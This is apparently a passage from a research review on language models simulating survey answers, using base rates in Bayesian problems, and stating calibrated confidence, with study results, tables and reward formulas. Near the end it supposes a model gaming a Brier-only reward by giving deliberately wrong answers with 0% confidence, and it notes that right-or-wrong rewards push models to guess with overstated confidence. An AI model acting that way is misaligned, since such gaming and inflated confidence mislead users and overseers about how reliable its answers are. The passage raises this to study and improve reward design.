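| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

One objection is that when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, almost any added variety will lower the error, even random noise. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, which draws partly on the same collection of Pew questions, an equal split over the options scored 0.363, about the same as GPT-4o with varied prompts. People who share a persona's traits also disagree for reasons unrelated to the order of the options.

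Jang and colleagues offer some evidence that the added variety is more than noise. They compared Democratic and Republican personas on 25 questions. The difference between the personas had the right direction on 16 questions with a fixed prompt and on 19 with varied prompts. Its correlation with the real party gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Pure noise would tend to blur the differences between parties, but a gain of three questions could easily be due to chance.

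Qwen3-8B provides stronger evidence. With varied prompts, its pooled answers moved closer to the distribution it wrote when asked for a description, and they ended up closer to that distribution than to an equal split. Varying the prompts therefore seems to bring out other answers that the model associates with the question. But on eight questions with only two options, varied prompts raised the error of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.15 to 0.22.

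### Fine-tuning on survey data

Researchers can also train a model on real survey answers. Suh et al. (2025) and Cao et al. (2025) trained the token probabilities of the answer options to match the distribution of answers within each group. If a group splits 60/40 on a question, the model learns to give the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. This directly addresses the missing variety, so one draw per persona would be enough.

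Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, built on this method. Their first stage minimises the difference between the model's distribution and the survey's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_b\sum_y P_{\text{model}}(y\mid b)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{model}}(y\mid b)}{P_{\text{survey}}(y\mid b)}$$

The loss is zero when the two distributions are the same for every group. But a survey may include only a dozen people with a particular set of traits, so their answers give a noisy estimate of how everyone with those traits would answer, and a model that matches them exactly also fits the noise.

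The second stage therefore trains the model on how answers change from one group to another. Suppose a survey has many young urban respondents but few young rural ones. The method estimates how answers shift between urban and rural people across all other combinations of traits. It applies that shift to the model's distribution for young urban people, then trains the model's prediction for young rural people towards the result. This assumes that living in a rural area has a similar effect on people of different ages, incomes and politics, which will not always be true.

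Huang and colleagues first tested questions for which they already had a small sample of real answers. They used 20 questions from each of five surveys and measured the Wasserstein-1 distance from the full survey results. Without training, Qwen3-32B had an average distance of 0.94. The small sample alone had a distance of 0.135, about one-seventh as large. Training on the distributions lowered the distance to 0.119, and adding the second stage lowered it to 0.103. They estimate that their method needs 53% to 69% less human data for the same accuracy.

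In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the training carries over to questions and populations that the model has not seen. They trained on part of the World Values Survey and tested on other parts. The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distances for Qwen3-32B, which are not comparable with those above because the dataset is different.

| Test | No training | Distributions only | Distributions and shifts |
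|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| New populations | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Both new | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

The full method reduced the error by about 40% when either the questions or the populations were new, and by about a third when both were. Llama 3 8B improved less in the hardest case, where its error fell from 0.097 to 0.079. So the models learned something more general than the answers in their training data, although the new questions came from the same survey.

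The comparison leaves out a simple alternative for new populations, which is to reuse the average answers other populations gave to the same question. If this were nearly as accurate as fine-tuning, fine-tuning would add little for new populations. It would still have an advantage on new questions, which have no earlier answers to reuse.

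## Base rates: recalling them and combining them with evidence

The share of a population that has some trait is also the base rate for judging whether one member has it. It is the probability to start from before considering evidence about that member. Base-rate neglect is the mistake of giving the base rate too little weight relative to that evidence.

The best-known example is a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run at night, in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the cab really was blue:

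$$P(\text{blue}\mid\text{says blue})=\frac{0.15\times0.80}{0.15\times0.80+0.85\times0.20}=\frac{0.12}{0.12+0.17}\approx 41\%$$

Many people answer 80%, which would be right only if half the cabs were blue. One explanation is that they ignore the 15%. Another, which *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (2007) discusses, is that they confuse the chance that the witness says "blue" if the cab is blue with the chance that the cab is blue if the witness says so. In one experiment, people who had learned to tell the two apart neglected base rates less often. The wording of the problem also affects how well people do. According to *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), 56% of people in one experiment solved a similar problem about a medical test when it gave counts of people instead of percentages.

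Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the evidence}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the cab is blue than if it is green. It is 0.80/0.20 = 4, so the odds that the cab is blue rise from 15:85 to 60:85, which is again a probability of 41%.

To answer a question that involves a base rate, a model has to read the base rate in the prompt or recall it from training, judge the strength of the evidence, combine the two and report the result. Current reasoning models no longer neglect base rates in problems that state all the numbers. Models still make errors when they have to answer without intermediate steps, recall the base rate, or judge for themselves how strong the evidence is.

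### Rates stated in the prompt

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested only how well models read a base rate from the prompt and report it, with no evidence to combine. One prompt described someone reaching blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and stopped just before the colour. The researchers compared the token probabilities of "red" and "blue". GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is about 50%. The gap between the two logits was about 5.8, when it should have been 0.01.

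The full test covered twelve models and about 200,000 problems. Some problems were about marbles, others described everyday situations, such as lightning striking a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, and others asked for a whole number drawn uniformly from a range. Many models followed simple habits. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the option listed first, whatever the numbers, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured the second. The models' answers also depended on the particular words used and on how common the numbers were in training text.

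Some models did worse than rules that barely use the numbers. If a bag holds 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the larger group's share is 66%. A rule that always assigns 70% to the larger group would be off by 4 percentage points. Assigning 100% to the larger group would be off by 34 points, and assigning 100% to the smaller group would be off by 66.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that researchers should ask a model to state the probabilities of events instead of inferring them from its token probabilities. By that argument, a mismatch between the token probabilities and the numbers in the text would not be an error if the model were only continuing a story. But Lovering and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to match those numbers, so the models failed at the assigned task. As with GPT-4o's 70/30 coin, this failure does not show that the models misread the numbers.

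### Learning a rate from coin flips

A prompt can also convey a rate through examples. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave open models a series of coin flips and measured the token probabilities of heads and tails for the next flip. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, in base and instruction-tuned versions.

With no flips in the prompt, every model leaned towards heads. The base models put heads at roughly 60% to 80% regardless of the coin's stated bias. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always land on the same side.

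Actual flips had much more influence. To see what Bayes' rule requires, suppose that someone's initial belief about a coin is worth $\alpha$ heads and $\beta$ tails. After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, the probability of heads on the next flip should be

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

If the initial belief is equivalent to having seen 7 heads and 3 tails, the estimated probability of heads starts at 70%. It falls to 45% after 2 heads in 10 flips and to 25% after 20 heads in 100. A biased starting point therefore matters less as the number of flips grows.

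The models broadly followed this pattern. Three flips noticeably reduced the error, although even 100 did not remove it. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were no better at learning from the flips, and the largest often did worse.

Gupta and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that models discount older flips. Their version multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 before adding each new flip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a flip from ten steps earlier has only 35% of its original weight, and even a very long history has no more total weight than ten new flips. This would keep the estimates noisy however many examples the prompt contained.

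Discounting is a mistake if the coin's bias is fixed, but sensible if it might change. In the main test it did change, from 75% heads in the first 50 flips to 25% in the last 50. The results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the model tracks the recent share of heads without any Bayesian updating. Not every model learns this way. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that GPT-4 tended to alternate between heads and tails, whereas someone learning about an unknown coin should expect heads slightly more often after seeing heads.

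### Do famous puzzles show skill or memory?

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 the cab problem, and it answered 0.4, which is almost exactly right. It did worse on a problem that describes a politically active woman called Linda. GPT-3 judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but many people make the same mistake.

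Both problems and their usual answers appear in many textbooks and articles, so GPT-3 may have answered the cab problem correctly by repeating the published answer. A better test would change the numbers so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from older laboratory experiments on people. Two bingo cages contain different mixes of balls. A die roll decides which cage to use, for example cage A on a 1 or 2, which gives A a base rate of one third. The subject sees a few balls drawn from that cage and has to say which cage it was, or how likely it is to be A.

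The researchers measured efficiency, which is the subject's chance of naming the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance. People scored above 96%. GPT-3.5 scored 12% below people in one experiment and 22% below them in another. GPT-4 roughly matched people, GPT-4o did slightly better than them, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, came close to 100%.

However, efficiency is a lenient measure. Suppose that two thirds of the balls in cage A are red, compared with half of those in cage B, and that the subject sees six balls drawn from one of the cages. With a base rate of one third for A, a perfect Bayesian names the right cage 71% of the time. Someone who ignores the base rate is right 66% of the time, which is an efficiency of 93%. Someone who ignores the balls and always says B has an efficiency of 94%.

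The models' written answers are more informative because they show which step went wrong. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often left out the base rate. GPT-4 usually identified the need for Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o made far fewer of these mistakes.

*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) also examines written reasoning. In its puzzle for schoolchildren, a card is hidden in one of three books, and 90% of the time it is in the book next to a cat. The cat says that the card is not there. It lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. If the card were hidden 100 times, the cat would say this 18 times when the card is next to it (20% of 90) and 9 times when it is not (90% of 10). The probability that the card is next to the cat is therefore 18/27, or 67%.

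Different reasoning models sometimes reached opposite conclusions. They tended to use formulas rather than count cases, and when Araya prompted them to count, they did so inconsistently. Counting helps people, but a model that applies the formula correctly may not need to count. The models had to say which object to paint and whether painting the book next to the cat was correct. With only three books to choose from, a model could get the answer right by guessing or by faulty reasoning.

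### A stereotype problem that hardly needs the base rate

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem about social groups. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after they were told that the man, or in other sessions the woman, had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, which let the researchers calculate the answer that each model's own estimates implied.

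Both models came close to the implied answers, as people had in an earlier study. But in at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Under that estimate, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor regardless of the base rate, so the calculation gives 100% for both a man and a woman.

The problem would be a better test if the models' answers had allowed for a few exceptions. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, and that 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. Learning that the person performs surgery then raises the probability that this person is the doctor from 70% to 98% for the man, and from 30% to 90% for the woman. Even then, the base rate changes the answer by only 8 percentage points. Near-perfect answers to this problem are therefore weak evidence that a model uses base rates well.

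The order of the questions also changed the answers. When the questions about what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery came first, Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions. When they came last, its median answer was 95%. The order affected people's answers less.

In a separate task, the models judged a person who had given the same kind of answer about a man and a woman. They criticized that person's competence and morals more harshly than people do. A model that classifies a base rate as offensive may therefore be able to use it correctly but be less likely to state the result.

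### New problems with all the numbers supplied

The clearest evidence on current models comes from Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. He wrote new scenarios about a test with a known rate of hits and false alarms, and varied the base rate. The correct answers are:

| Base rate | 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 80% hits, 5% false alarms |
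|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

On a scale of log odds, each increase in the base rate should raise the answer by the same amount, because

$$\ln(\text{odds after})=\ln(\text{odds before})+\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

When answers are plotted against the base rates on this scale, a perfect Bayesian's answers have a slope of 1, and those of someone who ignores the base rate have a slope of 0. The slopes were close to 1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the other models tested, and their errors were small. The problems were so easy for these models that they showed hardly any base-rate neglect, and Jhang therefore dropped his planned tests of whether another question format would reduce it.

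He then put the numbers into stories and ran several models with their reasoning turned off. The table shows the average error in percentage points, first when the model gave a single estimate, then when it had to write a starting estimate, a shift due to the evidence, and a final estimate.

| Model | Single estimate | Three-part answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning) | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 15.4 |
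| GPT-4o mini | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 27.5 |

The reasoning model made almost no errors, while the others were often far off. Part of the error comes from the test's unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 7 or 0 to 13, which Jhang mixed with ordinary percentages. Gemma's average error across both columns and two other formats was 6.4 points on the percentage scale and more than 10 on each of the other scales. Qwen3-8B's error, however, was largest on the percentage scale, where 44% of its answers to the stories matched one of the percentages in the prompt, as an answer of 80% does in the cab problem.

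The errors can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the easier test also let the model calculate before answering. Qwen3-8B had its reasoning turned off there too, but the prompt only required the answer to be on the last line. In a later test on four models, asking for step-by-step arithmetic cut the average error from 5.1 to 0.8 points. The three-part answer helped only Nemotron appreciably, perhaps because it requires the stages of the calculation but not the calculation itself.

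In the same later test, the error rose to 7.8 points when the models listed several candidate answers, and to 10.5 points when they also gave each one a weight. A similar format makes jokes and stories more varied, as the results on Verbalized Sampling showed, but variety doesn't help with a Bayes problem, which has only one right answer.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, provide further evidence that the success of reasoning models is not memory. They generated fictional worlds in which a model has to identify a protein's class from a series of experiments. The names and probabilities are new in each world. A class does not determine the result of an experiment directly. It makes certain hidden attributes $a$ more likely, and these in turn affect the result $y$, so the probability of a result for class $\theta$ is

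$$p(y\mid\theta)=\int p(y\mid a)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,da$$

The problem has an exact solution in the easier worlds but requires simulation in the harder ones. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, recent models calculated the exact answers in the easier worlds and stayed accurate over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answers in the harder worlds. No model could have remembered these answers, so their accuracy shows real skill at combining a stated base rate with stated evidence.

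### Rates the model has to recall

Outside textbook problems, prompts rarely include the base rate. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people, and that 10% of patients like the one tested have the disease. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 50%. A model that recalls the base rate as 5% will answer 32%, and one that recalls it as 20% will answer 69%, even if both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

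*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested language models' recall of US statistics from ten sources, on subjects such as health, work, drug use and crime. Some of the 169 tasks concern one trait, such as how marijuana use varies with age. Others combine two to five traits, such as the risk of diabetes for a 45-year-old woman who does not smoke and has a body mass index of 29.

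The researchers obtained the model's rates in two ways. First, they asked whether a person with the given traits had, for example, ever used marijuana, and averaged the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" over different orders of the options. Second, they asked for the probability directly, with a choice of ranges such as 5% to 10%. A score of 100 means the model's rates are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and a score of 0 means they are no better than an uninformed rule, such as giving all options an equal share.

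| Tasks | Best score, token probabilities | Best score, direct question |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 22 | 41 |
| Two to five traits | 17 | 33 |

Asking directly worked better, as it did for survey answers, but the scores were still low. The scale is strict for rare events because another uninformed rule, used for tasks with several traits, is to answer 0% for anything that happens to less than half of people. If the true rate is 10% in every group, this rule is off by 10 points, so a model that answers 20%, which is equally far off, scores 0. A model that picks the range from 5% to 10% scores only 75 because the researchers count its answer as 7.5%.

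The models' scores are easier to interpret when compared with a simple rule that gives every group the true average for the whole population. On 63 of the tasks with several traits, this rule would score 46. Plečko and colleagues conclude that if it were the baseline, none of the models would score much above zero, including GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, which did better than the open models. The rule has the advantage of using the true average, but it ignores how groups differ.

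*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross et al., 2025) compared models' recall with small samples of real data. It used 178 statistics on salaries, company finances and health. Most were for randomly combined conditions, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few of these figures are likely to have been published, so a model has to work them out from related knowledge. It answers with a probability distribution that shows its best estimate and uncertainty.

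The table shows how often o4-mini's best estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from a random sample of real cases.

| Real cases in the sample | Salaries | Company finances | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

By this measure, o4-mini's estimates were about as accurate on health as a sample of between 10 and 20 real cases, and on salaries as a sample of fewer than five. The results for company finances hardly change with sample size, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes even an average of 30 companies unreliable. By average error, most models did no better than a sample of five in any domain, so some of their estimates must have been far off.

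The models also tended to overestimate. The true value fell in the lowest quarter of the model's distribution more often than the 25% of the time expected with good calibration. A narrow distribution was a sign of accuracy for health statistics, but not reliably for the others. Changing the system prompt, the temperature or the way of asking made little difference.

Such estimates can still be useful. When Renda, Ross and colleagues used a formula to combine o4-mini's distribution with five real cases, the result beat the five cases alone about 70% of the time in all three domains. This shows that the recalled figures contain some information, but it doesn't test whether the model can combine them with evidence itself.

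Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recall more. In the one available test of looking the figures up, web search did not help GPT-4.1, which scored 0 again on 11 tasks where it had already scored 0. Search may fail because no web page lists the rate for such a specific group. An agent that downloads the survey data and calculates the rate could avoid this problem, but neither study tried one.

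### Everyday evidence without numbers

People make most everyday judgements of probability without being given a base rate or likelihood ratio. One example is how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues collected 210 such questions for *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026). Between 25 and 30 people answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each one 30 times.

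The models agreed with people about conclusions that people found very likely or very unlikely. They agreed much less about those in between, because the models rarely gave answers near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 avoided the middle less than the others. Randomness in people's middle ratings doesn't explain the weaker agreement, because when a new group of people rated 30 of the questions, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the first group's.

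The models' answers also varied less than people's on almost every question. This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a population, as it is with survey answers, but it is not in itself an error of judgement. The missing middle answers are more worrying, since they suggest that models treat weak evidence as if it were strong. But Kamath and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they can show only that models differ from people, not which is closer to the truth.

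The wording of new evidence also affects how far models change their estimates. *Hearsay or Fact?* measures how far a model's stated probability moves after one new sentence. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The new sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across all 15 model configurations, the stated probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points less with "Someone said that" than with the other wording.

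Giving less weight to hearsay is reasonable, because an anonymous claim may be false and so has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. But in the configurations where the researcher examined this, hearsay also moved answers in the wrong direction more often, which its lower reliability does not justify. When the question asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, fewer answers fell at the very ends of the scale, but in most configurations the new sentence also moved the answers less. Nobody has established how far the answers should move, so it is unclear which format is better.

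A test on laboratory data suggests that reasoning models can still give too little weight to what they believed beforehand. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose a series of experiments to find the best reaction conditions, and stated their beliefs along the way. The test relies on the fact that a rational person cannot predict the direction of their own next change of mind. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. On average, then, the next belief should equal the current one:

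$$E[p_{t+1}\mid\text{what is known at time }t]=p_t$$

The models' changes of belief were predictable in a way that showed they overreacted to new data. This happened with every model and data set, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. Their beliefs changed most after the first results, which seem to have replaced most of what the models had believed, and later changes were closer to what the data justified. As a result, chemical knowledge did not reliably improve the models' choices. Reasoning models updated almost perfectly in the fictional protein worlds, but there the prompt supplied both the starting probabilities and the strength of each piece of evidence, whereas here the models had to judge both themselves.

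## Stating how likely its own answer is to be right

A researcher can measure a model's confidence in its answer in at least three ways. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The researcher can read the token probability of "Canberra", which might be 0.90. They can ask the question ten times and count the answers that agree, perhaps eight. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence, which might be 95%. These figures often differ, and post-training and written reasoning affect some more than others.

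### Token probabilities before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options with letters and read the token probability of each letter. The largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the options were right. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because the models were biased against choosing it.

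For open questions, the model first proposed an answer. The researchers then asked it whether that answer was true or false and measured the probability it assigned to "true". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped it tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly when the answers were short.

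Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The predictions of models trained on trivia were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often much too low on other tasks.

Post-training tends to make token probabilities less reliable. The best-known evidence is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's probabilities matched its own accuracy much less closely.

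Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback seemed badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. This adjustment turns a 99/1 split between two options into 86/14 without changing which ranks first, so the model's probabilities were too extreme but still informative. The researchers warn that more intensive training could do damage that this adjustment can't undo.

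Calibration also depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral 7B, using probabilities over the meanings of their answers. The base model and a version tuned to imitate examples were better calibrated than a version that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective. Unlike imitation, preference optimization does not reward a model for matching the frequencies in its data.

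Another possible cause is the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of the training. The format does seem to contribute, because instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

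### Agreement among repeated answers

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared agreement among five GPT-3.5 answers to each question with the model's written confidence. The average AUROC, which is 0.50 for guessing, was 0.73 for agreement and 0.56 for a single written number. The gap was much larger on grade-school maths problems (0.93 compared with 0.55). Using agreement reduced the average calibration error (ECE) only from 0.25 to 0.19. Asking for several guesses with probabilities in a single call gave a similar error, 0.18, with a fifth as many calls.

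Agreement also holds up better when a model reasons before it answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested open models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model answered 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and the probability of the wrong answer rose sharply as the written reasoning approached it. By the time the model writes its final answer, the token probability mostly reflects whether the answer fits the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right.

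In these tests, reasoning often made the models more accurate but made their token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among ten answers remained a reliable sign of correctness and often became a better one. Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results.

However, agreement can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers are "Sydney", agreement is 100% even if that is wrong. Post-training can make this worse by concentrating probability on one answer.

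### The numbers that models write

Xiong and colleagues also tested written confidence on five models and eight sets of questions. Most of the stated confidence levels were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. The average calibration error ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's AUROC was only 0.63, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Higher accuracy can make a model's stated confidence seem more informative than it is. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on the grade-school maths problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, even though its stated confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

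*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from law school admission tests, where they got 59% right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

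People also show this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. For example, a model that always states 75% confidence is overconfident by 25 points on a test where it gets half the answers right, and underconfident by 20 points on one where it gets 95% right.

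Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%.

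The table shows LifeEval averages for six of the models. The first three are reasoning models.

| Model | Stated confidence | Actual probability | Answers that are multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 100% |

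The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Reasoning models also rounded less: 61% of their stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the others. But Claude Sonnet 4 rounded almost every stated confidence and still had a calibration error of only 0.063. Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm because it moves a number by at most 2.5 percentage points. Using only two or three high values is much worse.

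Michael and colleagues also compared written confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, though written confidence was often slightly better. The comparison favours written confidence, because the models reasoned before answering, which may have inflated the token probabilities of their answers.

### Why reasoning models can look both calibrated and overconfident

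A correlation of 0.94 seems to contradict other studies of reasoning models. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding only right answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have these scores, because its calibration error would equal its share of wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained with a right-or-wrong reward fits this pattern, with 78.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.211.

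LifeEval is an easier test of confidence because the prompt shows how hard each question is. A guess is more likely to fall within 20 years of the right answer than within one. On a maths problem, the model has to detect any mistake in its own working without help from the prompt.

The correlations also measure different things. The 0.94 figure seems to come from LifeEval alone, where the researchers could compare confidence with a known probability. On most tests they know only whether each answer was right, and even perfectly calibrated confidence correlates less strongly with that. The correlation is only 0.61 for the well-calibrated model described earlier, which gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 30% to the rest.

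The studies also used different models. Michael and colleagues tested commercial products and large open models, whose post-training involves more than a right-or-wrong reward. They did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how that training affects confidence. The training studies use much smaller models, but they can isolate this effect.

That effect depends on the test. In the study by Damani and colleagues, right-or-wrong training lowered the calibration error on the training task from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose towards the model's very high confidence. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The training also doesn't always remove the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the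 training raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B on maths from 0.64 to about 0.78.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance scores better on average than "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks score answers this way, so developers who train for high scores also train models to guess.

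With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would score $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, so the model would do better to abstain whenever $p$ was below 50%.

The right-or-wrong reward also ignores any confidence the model states, so a right answer earns 1 point whether the model gives it 10% or 100%. This removes any reason to report doubt, but it doesn't explain why stated confidence is so high. One reason is that it is already high before reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues tested three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and most stated confidence fell on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

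Damani and colleagues add a Brier-score term to the reward, a method they call RLCR. With $a$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the written confidence, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

Its average for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

$$E[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$, so the best report is the true probability. If $p$ is 0.6, writing 60% scores 0.36 on average, writing 90% scores 0.27 and writing 100% scores 0.20. Reporting the true probability scores $p^2$ on average, which increases with $p$, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

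The reward needs both the Brier term and the point for a right answer. With the Brier term alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would get an average penalty of 0.24. Adding the point for a right answer raises the honest answer's average reward to 0.36, while the deliberately wrong answer still gets 0.

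The logarithmic score would not work in this formula. It also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would again earn more.

RLCR does not stop a model from guessing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right still earns an average reward of 0.04, slightly above zero. But the model now maximizes its reward by reporting 20% confidence, so users can decide whether to ignore the answer.

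### What scoring-rule training achieves

Damani and colleagues reduced the calibration error on their training task from 0.37 with the ordinary reward to 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1%. On maths the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

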